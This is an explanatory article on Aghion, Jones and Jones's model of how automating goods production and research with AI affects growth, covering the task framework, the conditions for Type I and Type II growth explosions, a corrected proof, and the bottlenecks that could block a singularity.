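# Aghion, Jones and Jones on automated research and economic singularities

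## The model: growth, tasks and partly automated research

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examine what happens to economic growth when machines take over the tasks that produce goods and those that produce new ideas. Aghion works at the Collège de France and the London School of Economics, Benjamin Jones at Northwestern University and Charles Jones at Stanford. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in October 2017, and the University of Chicago Press published it in 2019 as a chapter of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. Charles Jones has since posted a marked-up copy that corrects several errors, including a wrong step in a proof about explosive growth.

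Aghion, Jones and Jones ask whether automation by AI speeds up growth and, if it does, why earlier automation left growth rates and capital's share of income roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. They then ask whether the answer changes once machines do research as well as production, and whether growth could speed up without limit or even reach a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. They treat AI as the latest stage of a process that runs from the spinning jenny through electricity to computer chips, which lets them use two centuries of experience to constrain the theory. They call the exercise speculation and hope it will shape a research agenda. Their results depend on the equations they assume for how goods and ideas are produced.

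### Why growth needs ever more researchers

The paper builds on a branch of growth theory that starts from a difference between ideas and things. A million workers who each need a computer need a million computers, but they can all run the same spreadsheet program at once, and its code has to be written only once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) explains that income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. Doubling both machines and people makes nobody richer, while a better design makes everyone richer however many people use it, so lasting growth in incomes requires a growing stock of ideas.

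New ideas come from research, and the idea production function is the equation that describes how. In its simplest form it reads

Ȧ = A^φ · S

where A is the level of technology (the stock of ideas), Ȧ is the amount that research adds to it each year, and S is the number of researchers. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the existing stock affects the making of new ideas. When φ is positive, past discoveries help, as a better microscope helps a biologist. When φ is negative, past discoveries get in the way, for instance because earlier researchers have already picked the easy finds.

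Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = S / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below one, the denominator rises as technology advances, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. For the growth rate to stay constant, S must grow as fast as A^(1−φ), which means g_A = g_S/(1−φ), where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Because researchers are people, their number can't grow faster than the population in the long run. With population growth n, long-run growth is therefore n/(1−φ). If n is 1%, this is 2% a year when φ is 0.5 and a third of a percent when φ is −2.

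Many earlier models in effect set φ to one, so that a constant number of researchers produces constant growth and a larger number produces faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on population growth. Later data support his argument, since the number of researchers has risen greatly while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. In his 2021 survey, Jones puts φ near −2 for the US economy as a whole.

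The long-run growth rate is the rate at which growth finally settles, and an economy can grow at a different rate for generations. Jones attributes only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual US growth since 1950 to population growth. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of the workforce in research. None of these can go on forever, and in the model each raises the level of income without changing the long-run growth rate. Together with smaller changes of the same kind, they account for more than 80% of US growth over the period.

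### Goods as a chain of tasks

The paper's treatment of automation builds on a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which machines take over one task after another. Output is Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), where K is the stock of capital (machines), L is labour and α is the automated share of tasks. In this model, more automation raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but neither rose this way in the United States for most of the twentieth century, despite continuing automation.

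Aghion and colleagues repair this by changing how tasks combine. Output in their model is

Y = A · (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

The integral runs over a continuum of tasks numbered from 0 to 1, and X_i is the amount of task i that gets done. One unit of a task takes one unit of labour before the task is automated and one unit of capital afterwards. The parameter ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At ρ = 0 the elasticity is one, the Cobb-Douglas case that Zeira used. When ρ is below zero, the elasticity is below one and every task is an essential weak link whose scarcity limits total output, however plentiful the others become. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe the limiting case, in which every task but one reaches infinite output and total output only equals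 the amount of the remaining task.

Let β be the automated share of tasks. Capital spreads evenly over those tasks and labour over the rest, so that each automated task gets K/β and each remaining one L/(1−β):

Y = A · [β · (K/β)^ρ + (1−β) · (L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −1 (an elasticity of one half), A = 1, one unit of labour, ten units of capital and half the tasks automated, output is 3.6. Unlimited capital would raise it only to 4, because the other half of the tasks still depends on the same labour. If machines take over half of the remaining tasks while capital stays at ten, output rises to 8.4.

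The same example shows the Baumol effect. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, take a shrinking share of the economy, while sectors with slow productivity growth, including many services, take a growing share and come to hold back overall growth. In the task model, accumulating capital makes automated tasks cheap. Because doing more of these tasks cannot replace the others, buyers spend a smaller share of their income on them. Capital earns 9% of income at first in the example, and its share falls towards zero as capital accumulates. Automating more tasks has the opposite effect, and going from half to three quarters of tasks raises capital's share to 47%. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that growth ends up limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones illustrates the point with computing in a passage from Conversable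 Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

Collecting the terms in β gives a more compact form:

Y = A · F(B·K, C·L), where B = β^((1−ρ)/ρ) and C = (1−β)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With ρ negative, both exponents are negative, so C rises and B falls as β rises. Automation therefore acts like a technology that makes every worker more productive and every machine somewhat less productive. Aghion and colleagues call this surprising, since one would expect automation to enhance machines. It happens because a given workforce now concentrates on fewer tasks, while a given stock of machines has to cover more. With ρ = −1, halving the number of human tasks multiplies C by four, because each remaining task receives twice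 the labour and half as many tasks limit output. Automation raises output only while machines are the more abundant input, meaning that each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks in goods production every year, the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it. C then grows at a constant rate, and eventually output does too. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth settles at 2% a year, while capital's share of income rises from zero to about one third and stays there. Labour keeps the other two thirds, even though its share of the tasks shrinks towards zero, because those tasks are essential and everything else has become cheap. This result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, since growth generally does not stay steady if the machines themselves also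 keep improving. Automation must also not outpace investment, or capital's share can rise to 100%.

### Machines in the laboratory

Research also consists of tasks, and machines have taken over many of them already. The authors list obtaining library materials, analysing data, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes. Other tasks have stayed with people. Computers invert matrices at great speed, as Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, remarks, while a human still decides which matrix to invert. To isolate what happens in research, Aghion and colleagues simplify the goods side to Y = A · L, with no machines in it, and put the task structure into the idea production function:

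Ȧ = A^φ · F(B·K, C·S)

Suppose first that the automated share of research tasks rises once and then stays put. What follows depends on the elasticity of substitution.

With ρ below zero, capital grows along with the economy and outpaces the number of researchers, until human tasks limit research. The equation then approaches Ȧ = A^φ · C · S. This is the simple equation with a larger constant, so for φ below one long-run growth is still n/(1−φ), but the level of technology is higher. If machines take over half of the remaining research tasks and ρ is −1, C quadruples, and technology eventually reaches 16 times its former path if φ is 0.5, or about 1.6 times if φ is −2. The adjustment can be slow. By Jones's calculation, an economy growing at 2% with a long-run rate of 1% takes 14 years to fall halfway to that rate if φ is −2, and 41 years if φ is zero. Growth would be faster during such an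 adjustment, but it would keep slowing. A one-off rise in automation raises growth permanently only in the older models with φ equal to one.

In the Cobb-Douglas case the equation is Ȧ = A^φ · K^β · S^(1−β), and a one-off rise in β does raise long-run growth. Better technology means more output, more output means more machines, and the machines now carry a permanently larger weight in research. Since capital grows at the same rate as output, g_A + n, the growth rate works out at n/(1−φ−β). With 1% population growth and φ at zero, moving from a quarter to half of research tasks lifts growth from 1.3% to 2% a year; with φ at −2 the same move lifts it from 0.36% to 0.40%. (Once β reaches 1−φ, the formula breaks down and growth explodes.)

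If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above one, research can do without people. Machines already perform some of the tasks, and doing more of those makes up for doing less of the others, so capital accumulation alone sets off explosive growth even if the automated share never rises again. Aghion and colleagues say that this happens "under fairly general conditions". Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, state the main condition, which is that ideas must not get harder to find too quickly. In the notation used here, φ must be above zero, but estimates for the whole economy do not support a value that high.

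Aghion and colleagues take ρ below zero as the natural case, partly because an elasticity above one would make growth explode even without new automation. History also gives some support for this choice. Jones notes in his 2021 survey that laboratories have been automating for a century or more, with computers, lasers and eventually the internet, but US growth has not risen as the Cobb-Douglas formula implies. He concedes that growth might have slowed without this automation, which weakens the evidence.

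### When automation never stops

A one-off rise is an artificial case, since machines keep taking over research tasks. Let them take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining ones each year. The human share 1−β then shrinks at rate θ, and because C = (1−β)^((1−ρ)/ρ), the boost to each researcher grows at the rate

g_C = θ · (1−ρ)/(−ρ)

If human tasks still set the limit, Ȧ = A^φ · C · S as before, and dividing by A gives g_A = C · S / A^(1−φ). For this to stay constant, C · S must grow as fast as A^(1−φ). Hence

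g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1−φ)

This adds one term to the 1995 result. With ρ = −1, φ = 0.5 and 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year, g_C is 2%, and technology grows at 4% a year with no increase in the number of researchers. Without automation, growth would fall towards zero with the same number of researchers. Continuing automation can therefore sustain growth in place of a rising population, because a fixed number of people concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks.

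In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy works through an example in which tasks cannot replace one another. Machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year and the number of inventors grows by 0.7%, so the number of inventors per remaining task grows by 3%. Each step up in technology needs twice as many inventor-hours as the one before, so it takes about 23 years, compared with a century if only population growth contributed. After a hundred years people perform only a tenth of the original tasks, but a step still takes 23 years. Growth depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks, and the share they have already taken over doesn't affect it until that share reaches 100%.

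The formula applies only if capital grows faster than effective research labour, C · S, so that human tasks remain the limit. The paper states this condition in a footnote. The 4% example meets it, because capital grows with output at 4% and effective research labour grows at 2%. If φ is −2 and the population is constant, the formula gives growth of 2%/3, or about 0.7%. But capital would then also grow at 0.7% while effective research labour grew at 2%, so machines would become the scarce input and the formula would no longer apply. Growth would instead fade to zero. With a constant population, automation can sustain growth in this way only if φ is above zero, which is the example the footnote gives.

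Population growth reduces the problem but does not remove it. When machines are the scarce input, research follows Ȧ = A^φ · K, and capital grows at g_A + n. Steady growth then requires (1−φ) · g_A = g_A + n, or g_A = n/(−φ). For φ = −2 this is n/2, compared with n/3 without automation. Automation can therefore raise long-run growth from n/3 to at most n/2, and it reaches that limit once g_C reaches n/2. Automating faster than that only increases the number of tasks that lack the machines to do them. The table shows the long-run growth rates for ρ = −1 and population growth of 1%.

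| Remaining research tasks automated each year | g_C | Growth if φ = 0.5 | Growth if φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 0.33% |
| 0.125% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0.42% |
| 0.25% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 0.5% |

Trammell and Korinek get the same two numbers from a different model, in which capital substitutes freely for researchers but production still needs labour. With an estimate that corresponds to φ = −2, they find that long-run growth rises from a third to a half of population growth. The agreement makes sense because in both models the supply of machines ends up limiting research, and that supply depends on an economy that still needs workers. They add that growth could be rapid for a time while capital moves into research. Long-run growth here depends far more on the sign of φ than on the pace of automation. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year triples long-run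 growth at φ = 0.5, but adds less than a fifth of a percentage point at φ = −2.

The model takes the pace of automation as given. Aghion and colleagues considered making it depend on research effort, but decided that too little was known to choose the necessary assumptions. In lecture slides on the paper, they acknowledge that automation proceeds at "just the right rate" and ask whether population growth might be needed to drive it. If it is, the claim that automation can replace population growth is much weaker, because θ would fall once the number of researchers stopped rising. Jones and Tonetti have since built a model in which new ideas improve the machines, and a task is automated when a machine can do it more cheaply.

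## Two kinds of growth explosion and the conditions for each

Growth can be very fast without being explosive. An economy that grows at 20% a year doubles its output every 3.8 years, and as long as the rate holds, each doubling takes as long as the last. Aghion and colleagues define two ways of departing from this pattern:

- In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date.
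- In a Type II growth explosion, output exceeds every finite level before some finite date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

In both kinds of explosion, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but at different speeds. Suppose the first doubling of output takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 40 years in total, so output becomes infinite by that date, which is a Type II explosion. If the doublings instead take 20, 10, 6.7 and 5 years, and so on (20 divided by the number of the doubling), their total length has no limit. Growth still becomes arbitrarily fast, but output is finite at every date, as in a Type I explosion.

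Writers who predict a technological singularity often give a date for it without making clear which type of growth explosion they mean. According to Aghion and colleagues, Vernor Vinge, who wrote about self-improving AI in 1993, appears to predict a Type II explosion. Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* puts the event around 2045, appears to them to expect Type I, with the date marking the start of the new regime.

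One objection is that infinite output is physically impossible. The economist Philip Trammell responds in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023), written for the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. He argues that the objection misses the point, since eternal exponential growth and eternally constant output are presumably impossible too. The types classify how growth accelerates under given conditions. In an earlier version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek write that the relevant possibility is a path that resembles a Type II explosion for some time, until land, energy or another limit begins to bind. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a model with a singularity can fit for only a short time and still describe growth over many orders of magnitude, because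 so much of the growth happens in that time.

### Machines that make all the goods

Aghion and colleagues give four examples of how AI could cause an explosion. The simplest starts when machines take over every task in goods production. Output is then

Y = A · K

and doubling the number of machines doubles output, because workers no longer limit it. If the economy invests a share s of its output, machines wear out at rate δ and technology grows at rate g, output grows at the rate

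g_Y = g + s·A − δ

This rate rises with A. Suppose technology grows at 2% a year, the economy invests a quarter of its output, 5% of machines wear out each year and A is 0.4, meaning a machine produces 40% of its value in a year. Output then grows at 7% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 17%, and after another 35 years growth is 37%. The growth rate keeps rising exponentially but is finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion.

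The example assumes that technology grows at 2%, but Trammell points out that it works without this assumption. If the number of human researchers is constant and φ is below one, technology's growth rate falls, but its level A still rises without bound, and so does s·A. With φ = −2, for instance, A rises with the cube root of time. Each doubling of A takes far longer than the one before, but the economy's growth rate still eventually passes every finite level.

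The investment share s is constant in all of the paper's models. Seth Benzell, the Unjournal's other evaluator, objects in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023) that this assumption "isn't well grounded" in the standard models of household saving. His own work with colleagues uses overlapping-generations models, in which young people save out of their wages and old people spend their savings. Automation shifts income from wages to the owners of capital, so the young save less, and in some cases investment falls enough to leave later generations poorer than they would have been without the technology. Benzell compares this to Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, in which society has highly capable robots but invests so little that it stays poor.

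Trammell and Korinek argue that saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration. When machines do all the work, the interest rate equals what a machine earns, which is A in this model. As A grows exponentially, a dollar left to compound grows double-exponentially, meaning that its growth rate itself grows exponentially. The return to waiting becomes so high that investors plan for consumption that also grows double-exponentially, and only an economy that keeps investing can deliver this. The argument fails if people's reluctance to postpone consumption grows without limit as they get richer. It also assumes that investors plan over the whole period. It does not cover a model like Benzell's, where the old leave nothing to their heirs and the young have to buy the entire capital stock out of their wages. Whether full automation of goods leads to an explosion therefore depends partly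 on who owns the machines and what they do with the income.

### Machines that do all the research

Now suppose that people still make the goods but machines do all the research. The idea production function becomes

Ȧ = A^φ · K

Society buys the machines out of its output, which grows with A. To show what happens, Aghion and colleagues first replace K with A, which leaves an equation in one variable:

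Ȧ = A^(1+φ)

The growth rate of technology is then A^φ. If φ is above zero, growth speeds up as technology advances. Separating the variables and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives

A(t) = (A₀^(−φ) − φ·t)^(−1/φ)

The expression in brackets shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at the date

t* = 1/(φ · A₀^φ)

As t approaches this date, A passes every finite level. With φ = 0.5 and A₀ = 1, the singularity comes at t* = 2. The table compares this case with φ = 0, where growth is exponential at a steady rate, and φ = −2, where growth slows.

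| Time | A if φ = 0.5 | A if φ = 0 | A if φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 1.99 | 40,000 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | infinite | 7.4 | 2.2 |

The unit of time in the table depends on technology's initial growth rate, A₀^φ. The singularity comes at time 1/(φA₀^φ). If technology initially grows at 2% a year and φ = 0.5, that is after 100 years.

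The complete model has a second equation, in which capital accumulates out of output. With depreciation and constants left out, technology grows at the rate K/A^(1−φ) and capital at the rate A/K. The product of the two rates is A^φ. Aghion and colleagues show that technology eventually grows faster than capital, so the square of its growth rate exceeds A^φ, and the growth rate itself exceeds A^(φ/2). If φ is positive, a singularity follows by the same reasoning as before. Machines that do all the research but none of the production therefore cause an explosion only if φ is above zero, and estimates for the whole economy do not support a positive φ.

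The table contains no Type I explosion. When the growth of A depends on a power of A, growth is either exponential, slower than exponential, or singular. Ord shows that the Type I case is missing because the equation uses a power of A. With Ȧ = A · log A, for example, technology grows double-exponentially and never reaches a singularity.

### Partial automation and the feedback strength

The third example needs no complete automation of anything, but it depends on the Cobb-Douglas case, in which human tasks are not weak links and a large enough automated share is sufficient. The model is

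Y = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

Ȧ = A^φ · K^β · S^λ

where α and β are the automated shares of goods tasks and research tasks, σ describes how strongly technology raises output, and λ describes how strongly extra researchers speed up research. The numbers of workers L and researchers S are constant, so only capital and ideas can grow.

Capital and ideas feed each other, since better technology pays for more machines and these produce further ideas. Trammell and Korinek derive the condition for an explosion in a few lines, for σ = 1. If capital stays in proportion to output, then K is proportional to A^σ · K^α. Solving for K shows that it is proportional to A^(σ/(1−α)), so 1% better technology eventually means σ/(1−α) percent more capital. The division by 1−α arises because the additional output pays for further machines, which produce output in turn. Putting this into the idea production function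 gives a growth rate of technology proportional to

A^(σβ/(1−α) − (1−φ))

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive. Rearranged, this condition says that the feedback strength γ exceeds one:

γ = σ/(1−α) · β/(1−φ) > 1

The second factor is how much 1% more capital raises technology after accounting for declining returns to research. The product, γ, therefore measures the strength of one full loop from ideas to machines and back to ideas. If γ is below one, each round adds less than the one before, and growth fades when the population is constant. If γ is exactly one, growth is steady in the long run. If γ is above one, each round adds more than the one before, and growth ends in a singularity.

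If α, β and φ are all 1/2, then γ = σ/0.5 · 0.5/0.5 = 2σ, so a singularity requires σ above 1/2. With the usual assumption that σ = 1, γ is 2, so automating half of production and research is enough. The result depends heavily on φ. At φ = −2, the same automated shares give γ = 1/3, and both shares would have to exceed three quarters for a singularity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to an economy with several research sectors. In its model, higher output pays for more research, and progress in one sector also makes research in others more productive. Growth explodes if these economic and technological loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

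### The faulty proof and its replacement

The condition γ > 1 is correct, but Aghion and colleagues' published proof of it is wrong. They tried to reuse the argument for fully automated research, multiplying the growth rates of technology and capital, but this time they replaced K with A, on the assumption that A is eventually larger. They then collected the exponents into A^(γ−1), which would imply a singularity whenever γ is above one. But the exponents add up to σ + α + β + φ − 3, not γ − 1. With σ = 1 and the other three at 1/2, the sum is −1/2, where the proof needs +1. A growth rate that exceeds a negative power of A need not rise, so the argument does not establish a singularity in this case.

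Trammell found the mistake and gave Charles Jones a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, writes that he was happy the proof was not trivial but always suspected a cleaner one existed. He made the problem one of his tests for AI models, and on 13 December 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a short proof that he calls elegant and wishes he had come up with himself in 2017.

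The new proof begins with a change of variables. In the original equations K appears in its own growth as K^α, and A appears in its own growth as A^φ. Both powers disappear if one works with

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

By the chain rule, the rate of change of k contains K^(−α) · K̇, and the two powers of K cancel. The same happens for a. With depreciation left out, what remains is

k̇ = c₁ · a^n and ȧ = c₂ · k^m, where n = σ/(1−φ) and m = β/(1−α)

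The constants c₁ and c₂ collect everything that does not change over time. Each variable now grows only in response to the other, and m·n equals γ.

The next step removes k. Differentiating the equation for ȧ, substituting the one for k̇ and integrating shows that once a is large enough,

ȧ ≥ C · a^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

and C is a positive constant. All that remains is a test for blow-up, which asks how long a takes to become infinite. Growing by a small amount da takes a time of da/ȧ, so the time needed to go from a₀ to infinity is at most

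∫ da/(C · a^η)

taken from a₀ to infinity. This integral is finite if and only if η is above one. That means m(n+1) > m+1, which simplifies to m·n > 1, or γ > 1. With σ = 1 and the other parameters at 1/2, m is 1, n is 2 and η is 1.5, so technology reaches infinity in finite time. Putting depreciation back subtracts a term proportional to k from the growth of k. For large values the growth driven by ideas outweighs it, so the threshold stays the same.

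### Automating both goods and research

Trammell's main complaint about this part of the paper is that Aghion, Jones and Jones play down what their own equations imply. If machines perform all tasks in both goods production and research, the result is always a Type II explosion, no matter how fast ideas get harder to find. Trammell writes that this "could have been the paper's headline result", but that the paper does not quite state it.

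The formula for γ already suggests why. As α approaches one, σ/(1−α) grows without limit, so γ eventually exceeds one for any φ, as long as machines contribute something to research. At α = 1 the formula no longer applies, but a direct calculation does. With σ = 1 and depreciation ignored, the equations are

K̇ = s·A·K and Ȧ = A^φ · K^β

Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives A^(1−φ) dA = K^(β−1) dK / s. Integrating both sides shows that in the long run

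A is proportional to K^(β/(2−φ))

and therefore

K̇ is proportional to K^(1 + β/(2−φ))

The exponent on K is above one whenever β is positive and φ is below two, which covers every case in which ideas get harder to find. Capital's growth rate then rises as capital accumulates, and by the blow-up test, capital becomes infinite in finite time.

If research is fully automated (β = 1) and φ = −2, technology (A) rises only with the fourth root of capital, so capital must multiply by 16 for A to double. But each doubling of A also doubles the growth rate of capital, so the next sixteenfold increase takes half as long. These intervals keep shrinking, as doubling times do in a Type II explosion. If capital starts out growing at 10% a year on this path, the singularity is 40 years away. With φ = −10, it would be 120 years away. As long as φ stays constant, how fast ideas get harder to find affects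 when the singularity happens but not whether it does.

By contrast, fully automating research alone produces a singularity only if φ is positive, because production still needs workers and technology has to supply all of the acceleration. Once machines can build machines without human help, capital grows at a steady rate even if technology stands still, so any lasting improvement in technology speeds up that growth. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat automating production as the more reliable route to much faster growth. They also find that research need not be fully automated for this result, because any positive exponent on capital in research is enough.

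Trammell also considers the four examples unsystematic and notes that they omit the case in which technological progress itself automates research, which can also be explosive for some parameter values. He found five errors beyond the five that one of the authors had already corrected, but none overturns the paper's central conclusions. He still rated the paper 92 out of 100 and called it the best economics paper published on the subject. Benzell gave it 80 and praised its distinction between the two types of explosion as an important innovation. Replying to the evaluators' points in February 2023, Aghion and colleagues wrote that "we agree with them all". They attributed the paper's wide scope to its origin in the first National Bureau of Economic Research conference on the economics of AI, which had brought the three of them together.

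### Self-improving intelligence

In the examples so far, machine intelligence improves as a by-product of automation. Many futurists tell the story in a different order, in which an AI first improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then transforms the economy. To represent this, Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, each with its own level of productivity. An AI that works on improving itself follows

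Ȧ_cognitive = A_cognitive^(1+ω)

This equation has the same form as the one for fully automated research, with ω in place of φ. If ω is positive, cognitive productivity becomes infinite in finite time.

If physical tasks are not essential, an intelligence explosion raises output without limit by itself. Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential. In that case, unlimited thinking has only a modest direct effect on the production of goods, but it can still make output explode through research. This happens if productivity at physical tasks improves at a rate that increases with a positive power of A_cognitive, because that productivity then explodes along with intelligence. The example therefore assumes that a superintelligence can find ways to improve physical work without limit.

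Ord questions the earlier claim that intelligence itself would reach a singularity. In a differential equation each improvement feeds back at once, but an AI needs time to design, train and test its successor. If that takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity however large the gains are. For instance, if capability A increases by A² with each generation, it grows double-exponentially, which is a Type I explosion, while the corresponding differential equation has a vertical asymptote, which is a Type II explosion.

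A singularity requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next, so if the first doubling takes two years, all of them together take four. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If they stop falling at some minimum and each generation improves on the last by a constant percentage, growth accelerates for a while and then settles at a faster exponential rate. A similar limit would apply to the loop between machines and ideas if building machines and doing research always take some minimum time.

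## What can block a singularity: essential tasks, physical limits and scarce resources

After giving examples of growth explosions, Aghion and colleagues list objections, which they describe as bottlenecks that AI cannot resolve. Each objection is that a premise of the examples is false. These premises are that machines can do every task, that ideas do not get much harder to find, that technology can improve every task, and that innovation stays worth the effort. Other economists have examined a further premise, that land, energy and raw materials do not run short.

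### Tasks that only people can do

If ρ is below zero and people permanently keep even 5% of tasks, those tasks limit output, which in the long run grows only as fast as people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might stay human for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

Aghion and colleagues leave open whether AI can ever perform all essential cognitive tasks. Some later versions of the objection concern physical work instead. In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, enough computing power can replicate any human task, so machines eventually take over all the work that limits growth. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes this assumption for physical tasks, drawing on the observation that perception and movement, which people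 find easy, take far more computation than logic or mathematics, which people find hard. In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and computing capacity grows by 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

The delay is long but finite. Human work lasts forever only if some essential physical task needs infinite computation or computing capacity stops growing. Even if a physical task can never be automated, the economy in Bara's model keeps growing, because the model combines cognitive and physical work in a Cobb-Douglas production function. People then keep a fixed share of income while output rises with computing power. A permanently human task caps growth only if the elasticity of substitution is also below one.

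Trammell and Korinek doubt that any essential task is impossible to automate. People have a finite set of physical and cognitive abilities, and machines that replicate all of them can do any human task, including tasks that nobody has invented yet. Such machines don't need to be cheap at first. If human work holds back a growing economy, wages rise, and at some wage even an expensive machine becomes profitable.

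This reply does not cover tasks that people value because a person does them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the example of chess, where computers beat every human player but audiences still follow human tournaments. Childcare, religious services and sport may be similar. Erdil and Besiroglu think such tasks realistically make up 5% to 10% of today's tasks, and they argue that with a share this small, output could still rise very substantially before these tasks limit growth.

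The objection also requires a human share that never disappears. If the share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the outcome depends on how fast it shrinks. Jones and Tonetti constructed examples of this kind, some in which growth explodes and some in which it does not. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, mentions a model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Even so, the wait could be long. Charles Jones argues that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up.

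### Ideas that get harder to find

Low estimates of φ rule out a singularity if machines do all the research while people still make the goods. But these estimates come from data on human research, and some of the difficulty they measure may be specific to human researchers.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas might get harder to find. One is the burden of knowledge, which Benjamin Jones described in 2009. Researchers must absorb what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it, and the amount to absorb keeps growing. This burden comes from the limits of human minds, so an AI that can absorb far more knowledge might escape it. The other is "fishing out", in which researchers make the easiest discoveries first and leave the hard ones. A better researcher does not help in the same way with this problem because, as the paper puts it, AI "would not change what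 is in the pond". Fishing out could also slow an AI's attempts to improve itself, which would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Trammell and Korinek give other reasons why machines might do better than the human record suggests. Many useful ideas combine earlier ones, and a large AI model could consider combinations too big for a human brain. As research has expanded, it may also have drawn in less able people, whereas a laboratory can run many copies of its best AI. A laboratory can also spend money on a larger, well-integrated AI system instead of more researchers, whose separate brains communicate slowly.

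They also describe limits that machines would share with people. Some experiments must wait for the results of others, so adding researchers speeds them up only to a point. Other discoveries depend on information that only real economic activity generates, and a million virtual Einsteins would soon run out of it. It is therefore uncertain whether φ would be higher for machines, let alone positive.

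If machines also make all the goods, a constant φ, however low, delays a singularity but doesn't prevent it. Only a stricter limit on ideas changes this result. If research has a maximum speed, technology can at best grow at a constant rate, and an economy with fully automated production has a Type I explosion instead. If the pool of possible ideas is finite, φ must eventually fall without limit, and technology stops at a maximum level Ā. The economy then grows at the constant rate s·Ā − δ, which could be very high but is not explosive.

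### Tasks that machines can do but not improve

In all the examples of automation, a single level of technology, A, raises productivity at every task. Aghion and colleagues instead give each task its own level, because some tasks improve much faster than others. The fastest computer of 2016 performed about 10^11 times as many operations per second as the Colossus machine of 1943. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and Carnot's theorem limits how much more they can improve. A plant that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 20°C can turn at most 66% of that heat into work. This limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which also constrains many other processes. Economic growth has not sped up despite the gains in computing, and Aghion and colleagues take this as a warning that even a superintelligence may run into tasks that it cannot improve.

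A short calculation shows how much such tasks matter. Suppose every task initially contributes an amount x, so output is also x. A fraction f of tasks then becomes infinitely productive, and the rest stay as they were. With ρ negative, infinity to the power ρ is zero, so the improved tasks drop out of the sum and leave (1−f)·x^ρ. Taking this to the power 1/ρ shows that output has risen by the factor

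(1−f)^(1/ρ)

With f = 0.9, the factor is 10 if ρ is −1 and 10,000 if ρ is −0.25. Both are finite, so there is no singularity, but the second is 1,000 times the first.

The formula assumes that workers and machines stay at their old tasks. If those no longer needed for the improved tasks can move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times its former input, and the factor rises to (1−f)^((1−ρ)/ρ). *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, treats no movement and free movement as the two extremes for workers. Its default is free movement, which it acknowledges may give an aggressive estimate of how quickly AI affects the economy. The table shows both factors for f = 0.9.

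| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Rise in output if inputs stay | Rise in output if inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 0.5 | −1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.33 | −2 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |

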